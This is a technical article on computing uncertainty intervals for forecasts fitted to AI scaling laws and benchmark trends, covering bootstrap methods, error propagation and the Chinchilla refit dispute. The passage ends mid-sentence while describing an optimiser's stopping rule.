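# Uncertainty intervals for forecasts fitted to AI scaling and benchmark data

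## What is fitted, and what an interval on the forecast claims

Forecasts of AI capability often come from curve fitting. A forecaster gathers results from existing models and picks a formula for how those results change with model size, training data, computing power or calendar time. The forecaster adjusts the formula's constants until the curve passes close to the data points, then reads off a value beyond the last point. AI developers use this method to plan expensive training runs, and analysts use it to estimate when models may reach some level of ability. The forecast is a single number, but the data behind it are noisy, usually sparse, and all on one side of the target. An interval is a range around that number that expresses how far off it could be. Different procedures for computing intervals account for different sources of error, so two properly computed intervals for the same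 forecast can differ greatly in width.

### Scaling ladders and benchmark trends

A developer who fits a curve to its own training runs works from a scaling ladder, a set of runs of increasing size made to one recipe. Each run contributes its size and its final loss. The loss of a language model is its average error in predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text it has not trained on. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of the number of parameters N (the model's adjustable weights), the number of training tokens D, or the compute C, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The makers of the language model Chinchilla popularised the usual form in 2022:

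L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, B/D^β is the penalty for finite data, and the exponents set how fast each penalty shrinks. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 Chinchilla runs that they reconstructed from a published plot, and judged the original intervals implausibly narrow compared with their own. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With those values, a model of one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, here 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the predicted loss to 2.131.

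*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) points out that such a fit holds only for one family of architectures, one distribution of training data and one training recipe, because all three affect the curve's shape. The ladders are also short. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers. Those that reported their number of data points usually had fewer than 50, and one had only four. Only 13 of the 51 involved training a model with more than two billion parameters. The survey found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond its data a scaling law stays accurate.

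People outside the laboratories seldom have a ladder. They usually have only each model's release date and its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Training compute would be a more natural horizontal axis than release date, but developers often withhold it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Fabricio F., 2026) audited the public record for 62 systems and found no training-compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample.

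The usual plot shows benchmark score against release date. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum, so long trends need some way of linking one benchmark to the next. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, onto a single scale by assuming that a score is an S-shaped function of the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Among models that were the best available at their release, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on this scale. Release date is only a proxy for growing budgets, better algorithms and new training methods, so the trend lasts only as long as those keep their pace.

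### Least squares, Huber loss and likelihood

A residual is the gap between an observed value and the curve. Least squares picks the constants that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Papers on scaling laws usually compute the residual in logarithms, as log L predicted minus log L observed, so that a residual of 0.01 means an error of about 1% whatever the size of the loss.

Squaring gives a stray run a great deal of influence, since a residual ten times larger counts a hundred times as much. The common remedy is the Huber loss, which Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, write as

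H(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) if |z| > δ

with δ = 0.001. (This is a score for the fit. It shares only a name with the loss of the language model.) Small residuals enter as squares and larger ones in proportion to their size. A threshold of 0.001 is an error of a tenth of a percent, which is less than the usual scatter between training runs, so in practice most residuals land in the proportional part. A run that misses by 10% then counts about ten times as much as a run that misses by 1%.

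Both methods can be interpreted in terms of probability. The likelihood of a set of constants is the probability, or probability density, that the model with those constants assigns to the observed data. If the errors are independent and normal with equal spread, the least-squares constants are the ones with the highest likelihood. Besiroglu and colleagues interpret the Huber loss the same way, treating exp(−H), scaled to integrate to one, as an error distribution with a normal centre and heavier tails. This matters for intervals because we can then express how much worse a curve fits as how much less probable the data would be under it.

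### Confidence, prediction and credible intervals

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should, over many repetitions of the whole study, produce ranges that contain the true value 95% of the time. The percentage describes the procedure, not the probability that the one range computed from this ladder contains the true value. Coverage is the share of ranges that actually contain it. When the procedure's assumptions fail, coverage can fall far below the stated 95% without any visible sign in the reported range.

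A prediction interval is a range for a new observation, so it includes that observation's own noise as well as the uncertainty about the curve. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a set of course notes on straight-line regression, compares it with a confidence interval using data on skin cancer mortality and latitude in the United States. At 40 degrees north, the 95% confidence interval for average mortality runs from 144.6 to 155.6 deaths per 10 million people. The prediction interval for a single location at that latitude runs from 111.2 to 188.9, seven times as wide. More data would keep narrowing the confidence interval, but the prediction interval would still have to cover the scatter among individual locations.

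Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior, which is a distribution of belief held before seeing the data. They give a credible interval, which contains a stated share of the resulting probability, such as 95%. If we accept the prior and the formula, we can say that the value has a 95% probability of lying in that interval.

Any of these can describe a constant in the formula or a value forecast from it, and the width of one is a poor guide to the width of the other. In the Chinchilla refit, B has a large standard error, 1,293 on an estimate of 2,085. The curve still fits the data closely, because a larger B paired with a larger β gives nearly the same data penalty over the token counts in the ladder. In the benchmark trend, the slope's interval seems fairly narrow but the forecast's is wide. Ho and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year for the slope, and over three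 years those two slopes end up 0.66 units apart. By the study's own conversion, that is a factor of about 11 in time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) at which a model succeeds half the time. Their published range for October 2028, 2.6 to 30 weeks, spans about the same factor.

### A straight-line extrapolation by hand

Suppose a developer has eight runs, at 10^18, 10^18.5 and so on up to 10^21.5 FLOP, and wants the loss at 10^24, about 300 times the compute of the largest run. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of compute and y the base-10 logarithm of loss. If loss were a pure power of compute, the points would scatter around a straight line, and ordinary least squares would fit it. For a line through n points, the standard error of its height at a target x₀ is

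σ · √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

where σ is the scatter of single runs around the line, x̄ is the mean of the x values, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that mean. For a new run at x₀, an extra 1 goes under the root to carry the run's own noise.

The eight runs are half a unit apart, with mean x̄ = 19.75. The appendix of *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortcut for equal spacing Δ, Sxx = Δ²n(n² − 1)/12, which here is 0.25 × 8 × 63/12 = 10.5. At the centre of the ladder, the second term is zero and the standard error of the line is √(1/8) σ = 0.35σ. At the target, 4.25 units from the centre, the standard error is √(0.125 + 18.06/10.5) σ = 1.36σ for the line and √2.845 σ = 1.69σ for a new run.

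To turn this into a range, suppose σ = 0.005, a scatter of about 1.2% in the loss. The developer has to estimate σ from the same eight residuals after fitting two constants, so the multiplier for 95% is the t value with six degrees of freedom, 2.447, instead of the usual 1.96. The half-width of the interval for the line at 10^24 is then 2.447 × 1.36 × 0.005 = 0.0166 in log loss. Since 10^0.0166 is 1.039, the interval is about ±3.9% in the loss. For a new run, the interval is about ±4.9%.

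| Compute (FLOP) | Standard error, line | Standard error, new run | 95% range, line | 95% range, new run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19.75 (centre) | 0.35σ | 1.06σ | ±1.0% | ±3.0% |
| 10^21.5 (largest run) | 0.65σ | 1.19σ | ±1.8% | ±3.4% |
| 10^24 (target) | 1.36σ | 1.69σ | ±3.9% | ±4.9% |
| 10^26 | 1.96σ | 2.20σ | ±5.7% | ±6.4% |

Most of the range for a new run inside the ladder comes from that run's own noise, while at the target most of it comes from uncertainty about where the line lies. The forecast is a weighted sum of the eight measurements, and Lourie and colleagues show that the weights grow with distance from the centre. In this example the largest run has a weight of 0.83, the smallest run −0.58, and one of the middle runs 0.02. Measuring the largest run's loss 1% too high therefore raises the forecast by 0.83%, and the same error in the smallest run lowers it by 0.58%.

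A range of ±5% is narrow for a target 300 times the largest run, and it rests on assumptions that a ladder cannot confirm at the target. The true relation has to remain a straight line up to 10^24. The errors have to be independent, roughly normal and roughly equal in spread. Independence fails if, for example, every small run was badly tuned and so came out too high. Penn State allows the two formulas only for targets within the range of the data, and a scaling forecast applies them outside that range.

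The straight line also omits the loss floor, which can cause more error than the noise. For example, suppose eight noiseless runs are generated from the refitted Chinchilla formula at 20 tokens per parameter over the same range of compute. A straight line fitted to them forecasts a loss of 1.56 at 10^24. The formula gives 1.96 and has a floor of 1.82, so the line forecasts a loss that no amount of compute could reach. Because the points curve, the fit leaves residuals, which are treated as noise in the regression, with a σ of about 0.010. The resulting 95% prediction interval has an upper end of 1.71, which is still below the floor.

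Fitting the floor as a third constant removes the bias but reduces precision, sometimes by a lot. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) notes that the floor's uncertainty is coupled to that of the amplitude and the slope. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to independent samples of small runs, the curves agreed well near the data, but the estimated floors varied widely, and the floor makes up most of the forecast far enough beyond the data.

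### Errors that an interval may include or omit

The hand calculation allows only for random scatter and the small number of runs. A fuller account lists six sources of uncertainty.

- Noise between runs: training the same model again on the same amount of data gives a somewhat different loss, with a median spread of 0.027 nats among the repeated runs in one public data set that Bryant and Liu examined, but 0.17 to 0.36 nats in three of its 18 repeated settings.
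- Few runs: with a short ladder the fitted constants depend heavily on which runs happen to be in it.
- Measurement of the score: a benchmark estimates ability from a limited set of questions, and the precision varies from model to model, with a median standard error of 0.187 for the least capable fifth of models in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) and 0.084 for the most capable fifth.
- The fitting procedure: the search for the best constants can stop short of them, and on four published ladders Mlodozeniec and Frei found that a standard search ended between 2% and 180% above the lowest attainable fitting error.
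- The shape of the curve: different formulas can suit the same points and part ways beyond them, as when *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) projected a plateau in the near future from time-horizon data to which the evaluator METR had fitted an exponential.
- A change in the process being forecast: a new training method, a different data mixture or a cut in spending can put future models on another curve altogether.

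Published intervals usually cover only part of this list. Many come from the bootstrap, a common method that refits the curve to many resampled versions of the data and uses the spread of the results as the interval. Bryant and Liu warn that such an interval describes the spread of the fitted curve but leaves out both the scatter of a new run around it and the error from a formula of the wrong shape. Some papers state what their intervals omit. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) reports 95% bootstrap intervals for its scaling laws' average prediction error on larger, held-out runs, for example 0.0020 to 0.0037 around an average of 0.0028. It resampled only the held-out runs and kept the fitted laws fixed, and it notes beside the numbers that the intervals exclude uncertainty from training seeds (the random starting points of the runs) and from fitting the laws.

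## Resampling the data to get an interval

The hand calculation for the eight-run ladder worked because a straight line with normal errors of equal size has an exact formula for its standard error. A law with a loss floor has no exact formula, but the bootstrap can still give an interval. Bootstrap variants differ in which part of the data they treat as random, and on a short ladder they can give intervals of quite different widths.

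### Drawing whole runs

The pairs bootstrap keeps each run's size and loss together as a pair. For a ladder of n runs, the steps are:

1. Fit the formula to all n runs and record the forecast.
2. Draw n runs at random with replacement, so that some runs appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Refit the formula to the drawn runs and record the new forecast.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times or more.
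5. Sort the recorded forecasts and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

The result is a confidence interval for the curve. To get a prediction interval, the analyst adds a randomly drawn residual to each forecast before sorting. The number of refits matters mainly for the ends of the interval, because few refits fall beyond them. For a 95% interval, 1,000 refits leave 25 beyond each end, and 200 leave only five.

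McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) used this version in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*. They trained language models on simulated faulty hardware that dropped random blocks of weights from the calculations, and fitted a separate scaling law at each of 17 fault rates. They used 16 model sizes, from 7.9 million to 930 million parameters, and the design they describe implies 104 runs per fault rate. For each rate, they resampled the runs and refitted the law 1,500 times.

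They call the resulting intervals conservative. The experimenters chose the model sizes, so a repeat of the study would include the largest models again, but a resample may leave them out. The upper end of the curve is then poorly constrained, and the refits vary more than fits from repeated studies would.

This matters more for short ladders. With eight runs, the chance that a resample omits the largest one is (7/8)^8, or 34%. About 2% of resamples contain three or fewer different sizes, too few to test a curve with three constants. In the ladder of McCourt and colleagues, the largest model accounts for four of the 104 runs, and a resample misses all four less than 2% of the time, so the extra width is probably slight. Readers also need to know which interval a plot shows. The coefficients in this paper have 95% intervals, but the bands around its main curves are interquartile ranges, which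 contain only the middle half of the refits. For a normal distribution, a 95% band would be 2.9 times as wide.

### Redrawing only the noise

A residual bootstrap keeps every run's size fixed, so no resample can lose the largest run. The analyst fits the curve, collects the n residuals, draws n of them with replacement, adds them to the fitted values and refits. The method assumes that a residual from the smallest run could equally well have occurred at the largest, an assumption that fails if small runs are noisier.

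The wild bootstrap avoids that assumption by leaving each residual with its own run and changing only its sign at random:

new value = fitted value ± residual

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) on text and on random walks over graphs. They fitted a power law with a floor to the loss, once against model size and once against the amount of data, and used resampling with 4,000 refits per curve to get intervals.

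With n runs, sign flips can produce only 2^n different data sets, however many refits are done. One of the text experiments had six model widths, so each curve of loss against model size has at most six points and 64 possible data sets. The 4,000 refits repeat each data set about 60 times, and each end of a 95% interval depends on the one or two most extreme data sets.

Both methods also give intervals that are too narrow on short ladders, because the residuals are typically smaller than the true errors. A curve with p constants fitted to n runs lies closer to those runs than the true curve does, so the average squared residual is only (n − p)/n of the true error variance. For a straight line through eight runs that is 6/8, which makes the standard error 13% too small. Multiplying the residuals by √(n/(n − p)) corrects this. Under the wild bootstrap, the standard error of the forecast at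 10^24 FLOP is about 19% too small. The shortfall is larger because the runs at the ends of the ladder influence the line most, so they have the smallest residuals, and they also have the largest weights in the forecast.

### Percentile and BCa intervals

Step 5 above gives a percentile interval. It works well when the refits scatter around the original estimate in the same way as estimates scatter around the truth, and when that scatter is roughly symmetric. Exponents and loss floors often violate both conditions. The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, uses the same refits but takes its ends from different percentiles. Barkeshli and colleagues give the full recipe, which needs two numbers:

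z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share of refits below the original estimate)

a = Σ(t̄ − tᵢ)³ / (6 [Σ(t̄ − tᵢ)²]^(3/2))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, tᵢ is the estimate after leaving out run i, and t̄ is the mean of those estimates. The correction z₀ measures bias, and the acceleration a measures how strongly the spread of the estimate changes with its value. Each nominal level q (0.025 and 0.975 for a 95% interval) then becomes

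Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z_q) / (1 − a(z₀ + z_q)) ), with z_q = Φ⁻¹(q)

Suppose that 60% of the refits fall below the original estimate, so z₀ = 0.253, and that a = 0. The interval then runs from the 7.3rd to the 99.3rd percentile of the refits. It shifts upward because refits tend to fall below the fit that generated them, which suggests that the original fit also fell below the truth. With a = 0.05, the interval runs from the 9.4th to the 99.7th percentile. Only about 12 of 4,000 refits lie above the 99.7th percentile, so BCa needs more refits than a percentile interval does.

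BCa moves the ends of an interval, but it cannot add variation that is missing from the refits. On a curve with six points, the acceleration is a rough estimate because it comes from only six fits, each of three constants to five points. BCa also corrects only approximately for an estimator that is badly biased.

### Propagating errors through a formula

The older shortcut needs no refits. It approximates the variance of a forecast as

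σ² = Jᵀ Cov(θ) J

θ is the list of fitted constants, and Cov(θ) contains their variances and covariances. J lists the derivatives of the forecast with respect to each constant, which measure how much the forecast moves when that constant changes slightly. For a straight line written around its centre, J is (1, x₀ − x̄) and the two variances are σ²/n and σ²/Sxx, where σ is now the scatter of single runs. Substituting these gives the standard error used in the hand calculation, which is therefore a special case. For a curve E + A·C^(−α), the derivatives with respect to E, A and α are 1, C^(−α) and −A·C^(−α)·ln C.

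*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to image-text models, with a t multiplier to account for the number of constants. It compared CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and MaMMUT, which also learns to write the captions. It used runs of up to 3 billion training samples to forecast the accuracy of models trained on 12.8 billion samples on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark.

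| Model | Forecast | 95% interval | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 79.6% | 78.8–80.4% | 79.2% |
| MaMMUT | 82.0% | 81.5–82.6% | 80.3% |

The MaMMUT result missed its forecast by about three times the half-width of the interval. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the miss to repetition, because the large run went through a data set of 1.4 billion samples about nine times, while the fitted law describes training with little or no repetition. That is plausible, but the CLIP model was trained with the same amount of repetition and fell only 0.4 points short. Both intervals also cover only the fitted curve, and a prediction interval would have been wider.

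A normal approximation fails when a constant is poorly determined and cannot be negative, like B in the Chinchilla refit. The normal 95% interval for B runs from −449 to 4,619, but a negative B would mean that adding data raises the loss. Calculating the interval for the logarithm of B and converting back gives roughly 620 to 7,030.

Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, worked on the log scale for a similar reason. Their models predict the energies and forces of atomic structures. They estimated a covariance matrix for the logarithms of the constants, drew 1,000 sets of constants from the matching normal distribution, converted each set back to the original scale and took percentiles. This method preserves the correlations between constants, allows lopsided intervals and takes far less computation than refitting.

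Keane and colleagues fit each curve's three constants to eight training-set sizes, which leaves five degrees of freedom. The appropriate t multiplier is 2.57, but normal draws correspond to 1.96, so the intervals are about 24% too narrow. Even if the method's other assumptions hold, a stated 95% interval has only about 89% coverage. The error floor is a harder problem. They found that it could collapse to nearly zero depending on how they weighted the points, and they caution against reading much into it. Near zero, large changes in the floor's logarithm hardly move the curve, so a covariance calculated at the fitted value describes the uncertainty poorly. They also inverted the matrix with a pseudo-inverse, which assigns zero variance to any combination of the constants it treats as wholly undetermined, when the variance should be infinite.

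The table compares the procedures on the eight-run ladder, using the forecast at 10^24 FLOP. The comparison assumes that the true relation is a straight line with normal errors, so any shortfall comes from the procedure.

| Procedure for a stated 95% interval | Typical half-width, in true standard errors | Range for the line | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with t multiplier | 2.45 | ±3.9% | 95% |
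| Formula with normal multiplier or normal draws | 1.96 | ±3.1% | 90% |
| Residual bootstrap, residuals not rescaled | 1.70 | ±2.7% | 86% |
| Wild bootstrap with sign flips | 1.59 | ±2.5% | about 80% |

The t formula is better for a nearly linear fit to a handful of runs. The bootstrap is more useful when there are dozens of runs and the curve has a floor, because it can reflect a skewed distribution, while the t formula assumes a symmetric one.

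### Subsamples that overlap too much

Some analysts refit to random subsets of the runs, for example 90% drawn without replacement, and report the spread of the results as the interval. This avoids duplicated runs, but any two subsets share most of their data, so their results vary far less than those of two independent studies would.

The size of the error follows from the simplest case, a mean of n independent values with variance s². The quantity wanted is the variance of the full mean, s²/n. For a subset of m values drawn without replacement, the variance of the subset's mean around the full mean is

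(s²/m) · (1 − m/n) = s²(n − m)/(mn)

Dividing s²/n by this gives m/(n − m). The spread of the subset results must therefore be multiplied by

√(m/(n − m))

| Share of runs in each subset | Multiply the spread by | Coverage of a "95%" interval without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 95% |
| 80% | 2 | 67% |
| 90% | 3 | 49% |

Suppose the full fit gives an exponent of 0.35 and the middle 95% of exponents from refits to 90% subsets runs from 0.34 to 0.36. The corrected interval is 0.32 to 0.38. Without the correction, an interval labelled 95% would miss the true exponent about half the time.

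The same factor applies to a fitted constant or a forecast as long as it responds almost linearly to small changes in the data, which a loss floor may not do. Removing a tenth of the runs moves the fit only slightly, and multiplying that movement by three assumes that the response stays linear for larger changes. Subsets of half the runs need no multiplier and move the fit about as far as sampling error would, so they are safer when the ladder has enough runs to fit on half of them.

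### Runs that share an error

All the calculations so far treat observations as independent. But many scaling data sets contain several readings from one training run, or from runs that branched off the same run. If that shared run happened to go badly, its loss readings will all be too high, and a bootstrap that draws readings one at a time will treat this shared error as several independent ones.

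In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, runs with different training budgets share a trunk trained at a constant learning rate, which saves a lot of compute. Each run branches off for the last 10% of its budget, when the learning rate falls. A run of 50 million image presentations therefore leaves the trunk at 45 million, while a run of 100 million continues along it. However, the study tested its scaling law on continuations of the runs it had used to fit the law, and its bootstrap drew the tested runs as if they were independent.

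*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) fits a law to more than 1,000 loss observations. Its models route each token to a few of many sub-networks and pass it through the same layers several times. The sweep covers three model sizes, five training lengths, five expert counts and six numbers of passes, for a total of 450 combinations. More than half of the observations must therefore share a combination with another one, unless some were recorded between the listed training lengths. In either case, many of them are probably losses from different points in the same run.

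A standard formula from survey sampling shows how far off the standard error can be when readings from the same run are treated as independent. If each run supplies k readings whose errors have correlation ρ, the variance of an average is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be if the errors were independent. Ten readings per run with a correlation of 0.8 give a factor of 8.2, so the true standard error is 2.9 times the one calculated by assuming independence. Subsampling 90% of such readings would make the interval narrower still. The chance that a subset drops all ten readings of a given run is about one in ten billion, so practically every run remains in every refit. Together the two errors would make the interval nearly nine times too narrow.

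This calculation applies to comparisons between runs, such as those measuring the effect of model size. An error shared by all readings from one run partly cancels in estimates of how the loss falls during that run.

A cluster bootstrap accounts for errors that observations share. The analyst groups all observations that share an error, draws whole groups with replacement, and refits. If the errors are nested, the draws can be nested too, as in METR's three-level bootstrap for time horizons. The method needs many groups, because five groups provide only five independent pieces of information, however many observations each contains.

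Shared data can also link separate curves. Keane and colleagues fitted one curve for each of ten ways of choosing training structures, and all ten curves include the same model trained on the full data set. If that model's result came out too low, it lowered the end of every curve. Two curves can be compared in a way that accounts for this link by refitting both to each resample and recording the difference between them, whereas checking whether their intervals overlap ignores it.

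### Steps left out of the refits

A bootstrap measures uncertainty only from the steps it repeats. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* kept its fitted laws fixed, so its intervals show only how the average error would change with a different mix of test configurations. Each data set had between 10 and 24 configurations, and resampling them 10,000 times does not add new ones. To include uncertainty from the fit, each repetition would have to resample the fitting runs and refit the law before drawing the test runs.

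Fixing one constant has a similar effect. McCourt and colleagues set the loss floor at 1.55 in every refit because none of their models came close enough to the floor to determine it. They report that a floor of 1.85 would mainly change the size exponent and would not change their qualitative results. Their intervals are therefore valid only for that floor, and someone forecasting the loss of a much larger model would need to vary it.

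Barkeshli and colleagues leave a larger step out of the bootstrap for their compute-optimal fits. They first fitted a small neural network to the measured losses, evaluated it on a grid of 50 or 100 sizes in each direction, and took the lowest loss at each compute budget. They then bootstrapped a power law through those points, using 200 refits because the intervals had stopped changing by then. But the points come from a smooth surface, so their residuals mostly reflect the mismatch between that surface and a power law. Going from 50 grid points to 100 would narrow such an interval by a factor of about 1.4 without any new training runs. A sound version would resample the training runs and refit the network each time.

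Refits can also inherit the original search. For their one-variable curves, Barkeshli and colleagues began the original search from 40 starting points and kept the best result, but began every refit from that solution. Warm-starting saves time and does no harm if the fitting error has a single valley. If it has several, the refits tend to stay in the original valley even when the altered data would fit better in another, and the interval omits the distance between them. They also discarded refits that failed. Searches probably fail most often on the data sets that push a constant to an extreme, so discarding them can trim the tails. A cheap check is to repeat a hundred refits from all 40 starting points, compare the forecasts, and report the number of failures. (The Chinchilla team's bootstrap had a related fault, searches that stopped too early.)

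Instead of an interval, Chen and colleagues used the typical error of their fit, 0.0037, as the smallest predicted improvement worth acting on. That was the error for points inside the sweep. When they fitted the simpler version of the law, without experts, to all but the largest models and tested it on those, the error was 0.0128. They applied the 0.0037 threshold to designs with up to 2.4 billion active parameters, although the largest models in the sweep had 1.0 billion.

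### Errors that no resampling can show

Resampling can reveal only variation present in the data. The runs in a ladder trained with one recipe form a single cluster with respect to recipe, so resampling them can't show how another data mixture or optimizer would have changed the results. If every small run had a poorly chosen learning rate, every resample has the same resulting bias.

Keeping only the best runs before fitting also removes variation. Barkeshli and colleagues trained three models from different random seeds at each setting and kept the lowest loss. With normal noise, the lowest of three losses has a standard deviation 25% smaller than a single run's and is on average 0.85 single-run standard deviations below the mean. An interval fitted to these points therefore describes the best of three runs, and a developer who can afford only one large run should expect a somewhat higher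 loss and more scatter. Barkeshli and colleagues also note that their constants depend on the range of sizes used in the fit, and that a full interval should account for this.

For a distant forecast, the most serious error that a bootstrap interval leaves out is the error from fitting a curve of the wrong shape. For the straight line fitted earlier to noiseless runs from the Chinchilla formula, the upper end of a residual bootstrap interval is about 1.65, far below the true loss of 1.96. The refits give similar forecasts because they all use a straight line, which is the wrong shape for these data.

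In the image-text study, for example, Nezhurina and colleagues made two forecasts from the same set of experiments. For one, they estimated accuracy from compute. For the other, they estimated the best number of training samples for the compute budget, then the accuracy for that number of samples. For MaMMUT at the same compute budget, the first forecast had an interval of 81.5% to 82.6%, and the second was 79.9%, with a 95% interval of 79.5% to 80.4%. The two intervals do not overlap, and neither includes the error from choosing one method over the other.

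## Checking that the fit has converged: the Chinchilla dispute

Every interval in the previous section relies on each refit finding the constants that best fit its resample. A search that stops early can give the wrong forecast and a very narrow interval, because refits that barely move from their shared starting point end with similar constants. Both happened in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. Many papers had used the faulty constants by the time Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data two years later.

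### Three estimates of the same exponent

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters to find the compute-optimal split, the division of a compute budget between parameters and training tokens that gives the lowest loss. They assumed that the best number of parameters, N, grows with compute, C, as C^a, and that the best number of tokens, D, grows as C^b. Since C is roughly 6ND, a and b must add up to 1.

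They estimated the exponents in three ways. In the training-curve method, they trained each model size for four different lengths, found the size with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute levels, and fitted a power law to those sizes. In the IsoFLOP method, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of various sizes at each, and used a parabola to find the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) later found systematic biases in this use of a parabola. In the parametric method, they fitted the usual formula for L(N, D) to the final losses of all the runs and calculated a from its exponents as β/(α + β).

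| Method | a | 80% interval for a | b | 80% interval for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 | 0.50 | 0.501–0.512 |
| IsoFLOP | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 | 0.51 | 0.483–0.529 |
| Parametric | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 | 0.54 | 0.542–0.543 |

The intervals run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of 100 refits, each to 80% of the data. The parametric interval for a, in the last row, is suspiciously narrow. It is 0.001 wide, compared with 0.072 for IsoFLOP, although the two methods share many runs. The parametric estimate of 0.46 also lies outside this interval, and rounding does not explain this, because the unrounded constants give 0.457. Finally, a and b must sum to 1, so a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for a implies 0.545 to 0.546 for b, but the printed range is 0.542 to 0.543.

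The parametric method also recommended smaller models. For the compute DeepMind had spent on Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, it recommended 40 billion parameters, while the training-curve method recommended 67 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to the Huber loss, which gave little weight to the small-compute runs, and to a slight curvature in the relation between compute and the best model size. Because they trained Chinchilla near the upper end of the range, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the faulty fit did it little harm, and it clearly outperformed Gopher.

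### The refit

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from one scatter plot in the Chinchilla paper's PDF. The plot was stored as vector graphics, so they could read each point's position from the file and work out its loss from its colour. They recovered 245 runs and dropped five outliers. They then fitted the same formula with the same Huber threshold, starting from the same grid of initial values, and estimated standard errors using a pairs bootstrap with 4,000 refits.

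| Constant | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.4 (1,293) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.452 | 0.457 | 0.513 (0.018) |

Individually, A, B and α do not differ significantly between the two fits, but E and β do. The new value of a agrees with the estimates from the other two methods, which removes most of the gap that Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed to the Huber loss and curvature. The refit used the same Huber loss, so the loss cannot have been the main cause of the gap.

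Besiroglu and colleagues compared the two fits by treating the Huber loss as a likelihood. The log-likelihood of the reconstructed data is 879.8 under the refit and 837.8 under the original unrounded constants. If the original constants were correct and the runs independent, twice the difference would follow a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, and a value as high as the observed 84 would have a probability of about 10^−16. Averaged over the 240 runs, the difference of 42 corresponds to a typical residual about 19% larger under the original constants. A difference of that size is hard to see on a plot, which shows how a search can stop at a curve that looks reasonable but has quite different constants.

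The best-known claim in the replication is that an interval as narrow as the original's would need 600,000 training runs. An 80% interval is 2.56 standard errors wide, so the refit's interval for a runs from 0.490 to 0.536, a width of 0.046. This is 46 times the width of the original. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so matching the original would take 46² = 2,116 times as many runs. Besiroglu and colleagues give this multiplier, but they also give 2,500, which comes from rounding 46 to 50 before squaring. They get 600,000 by multiplying the refit's 240 runs by 2,500. Multiplying by 2,116 instead gives about 508,000.

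Neither total is precise. The ends of the original interval are reported to only three decimals, so its true width could be anything up to 0.002, and that width would take about 128,000 runs. If Hoffmann and colleagues drew their subsets without replacement, the correction for overlapping subsamples doubles the interval and divides the number of runs needed by four, to about 32,000. This is still far more than the 400 to 500 runs they probably had, so the conclusion holds despite the faulty arithmetic.

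### Averaged losses and early stopping

In the first version of the replication, Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain the narrow interval. They considered whether the original team had fitted the losses recorded during training as well as the final ones, which would have supplied hundreds of thousands of points, but thought this unlikely. The revised version reports an explanation from Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the original paper's lead authors. His team had averaged the fitting loss over the runs instead of summing it, which made the loss so small that the optimiser stopped before it reached the best constants. The bootstrap refits stopped early for the same reason. The replication team reported that repeating this mistake on the reconstructed data reproduces the original constants, which supports both the explanation and the reconstruction.

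In principle, averaging changes nothing, because the constants with the lowest sum also have the lowest average. It matters because of the rule for when to stop. Hoffmann and colleagues used L-BFGS, an algorithm that moves the constants downhill in steps, but their paper does not name the software. The settings in SciPy, a widely used library of numerical routines, show how the fault can arise. Its version of the algorithm stops when

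(f_old − f_new) / max(|f_old|, |f_new|, 1) ≤ 2.2 × 10^−9

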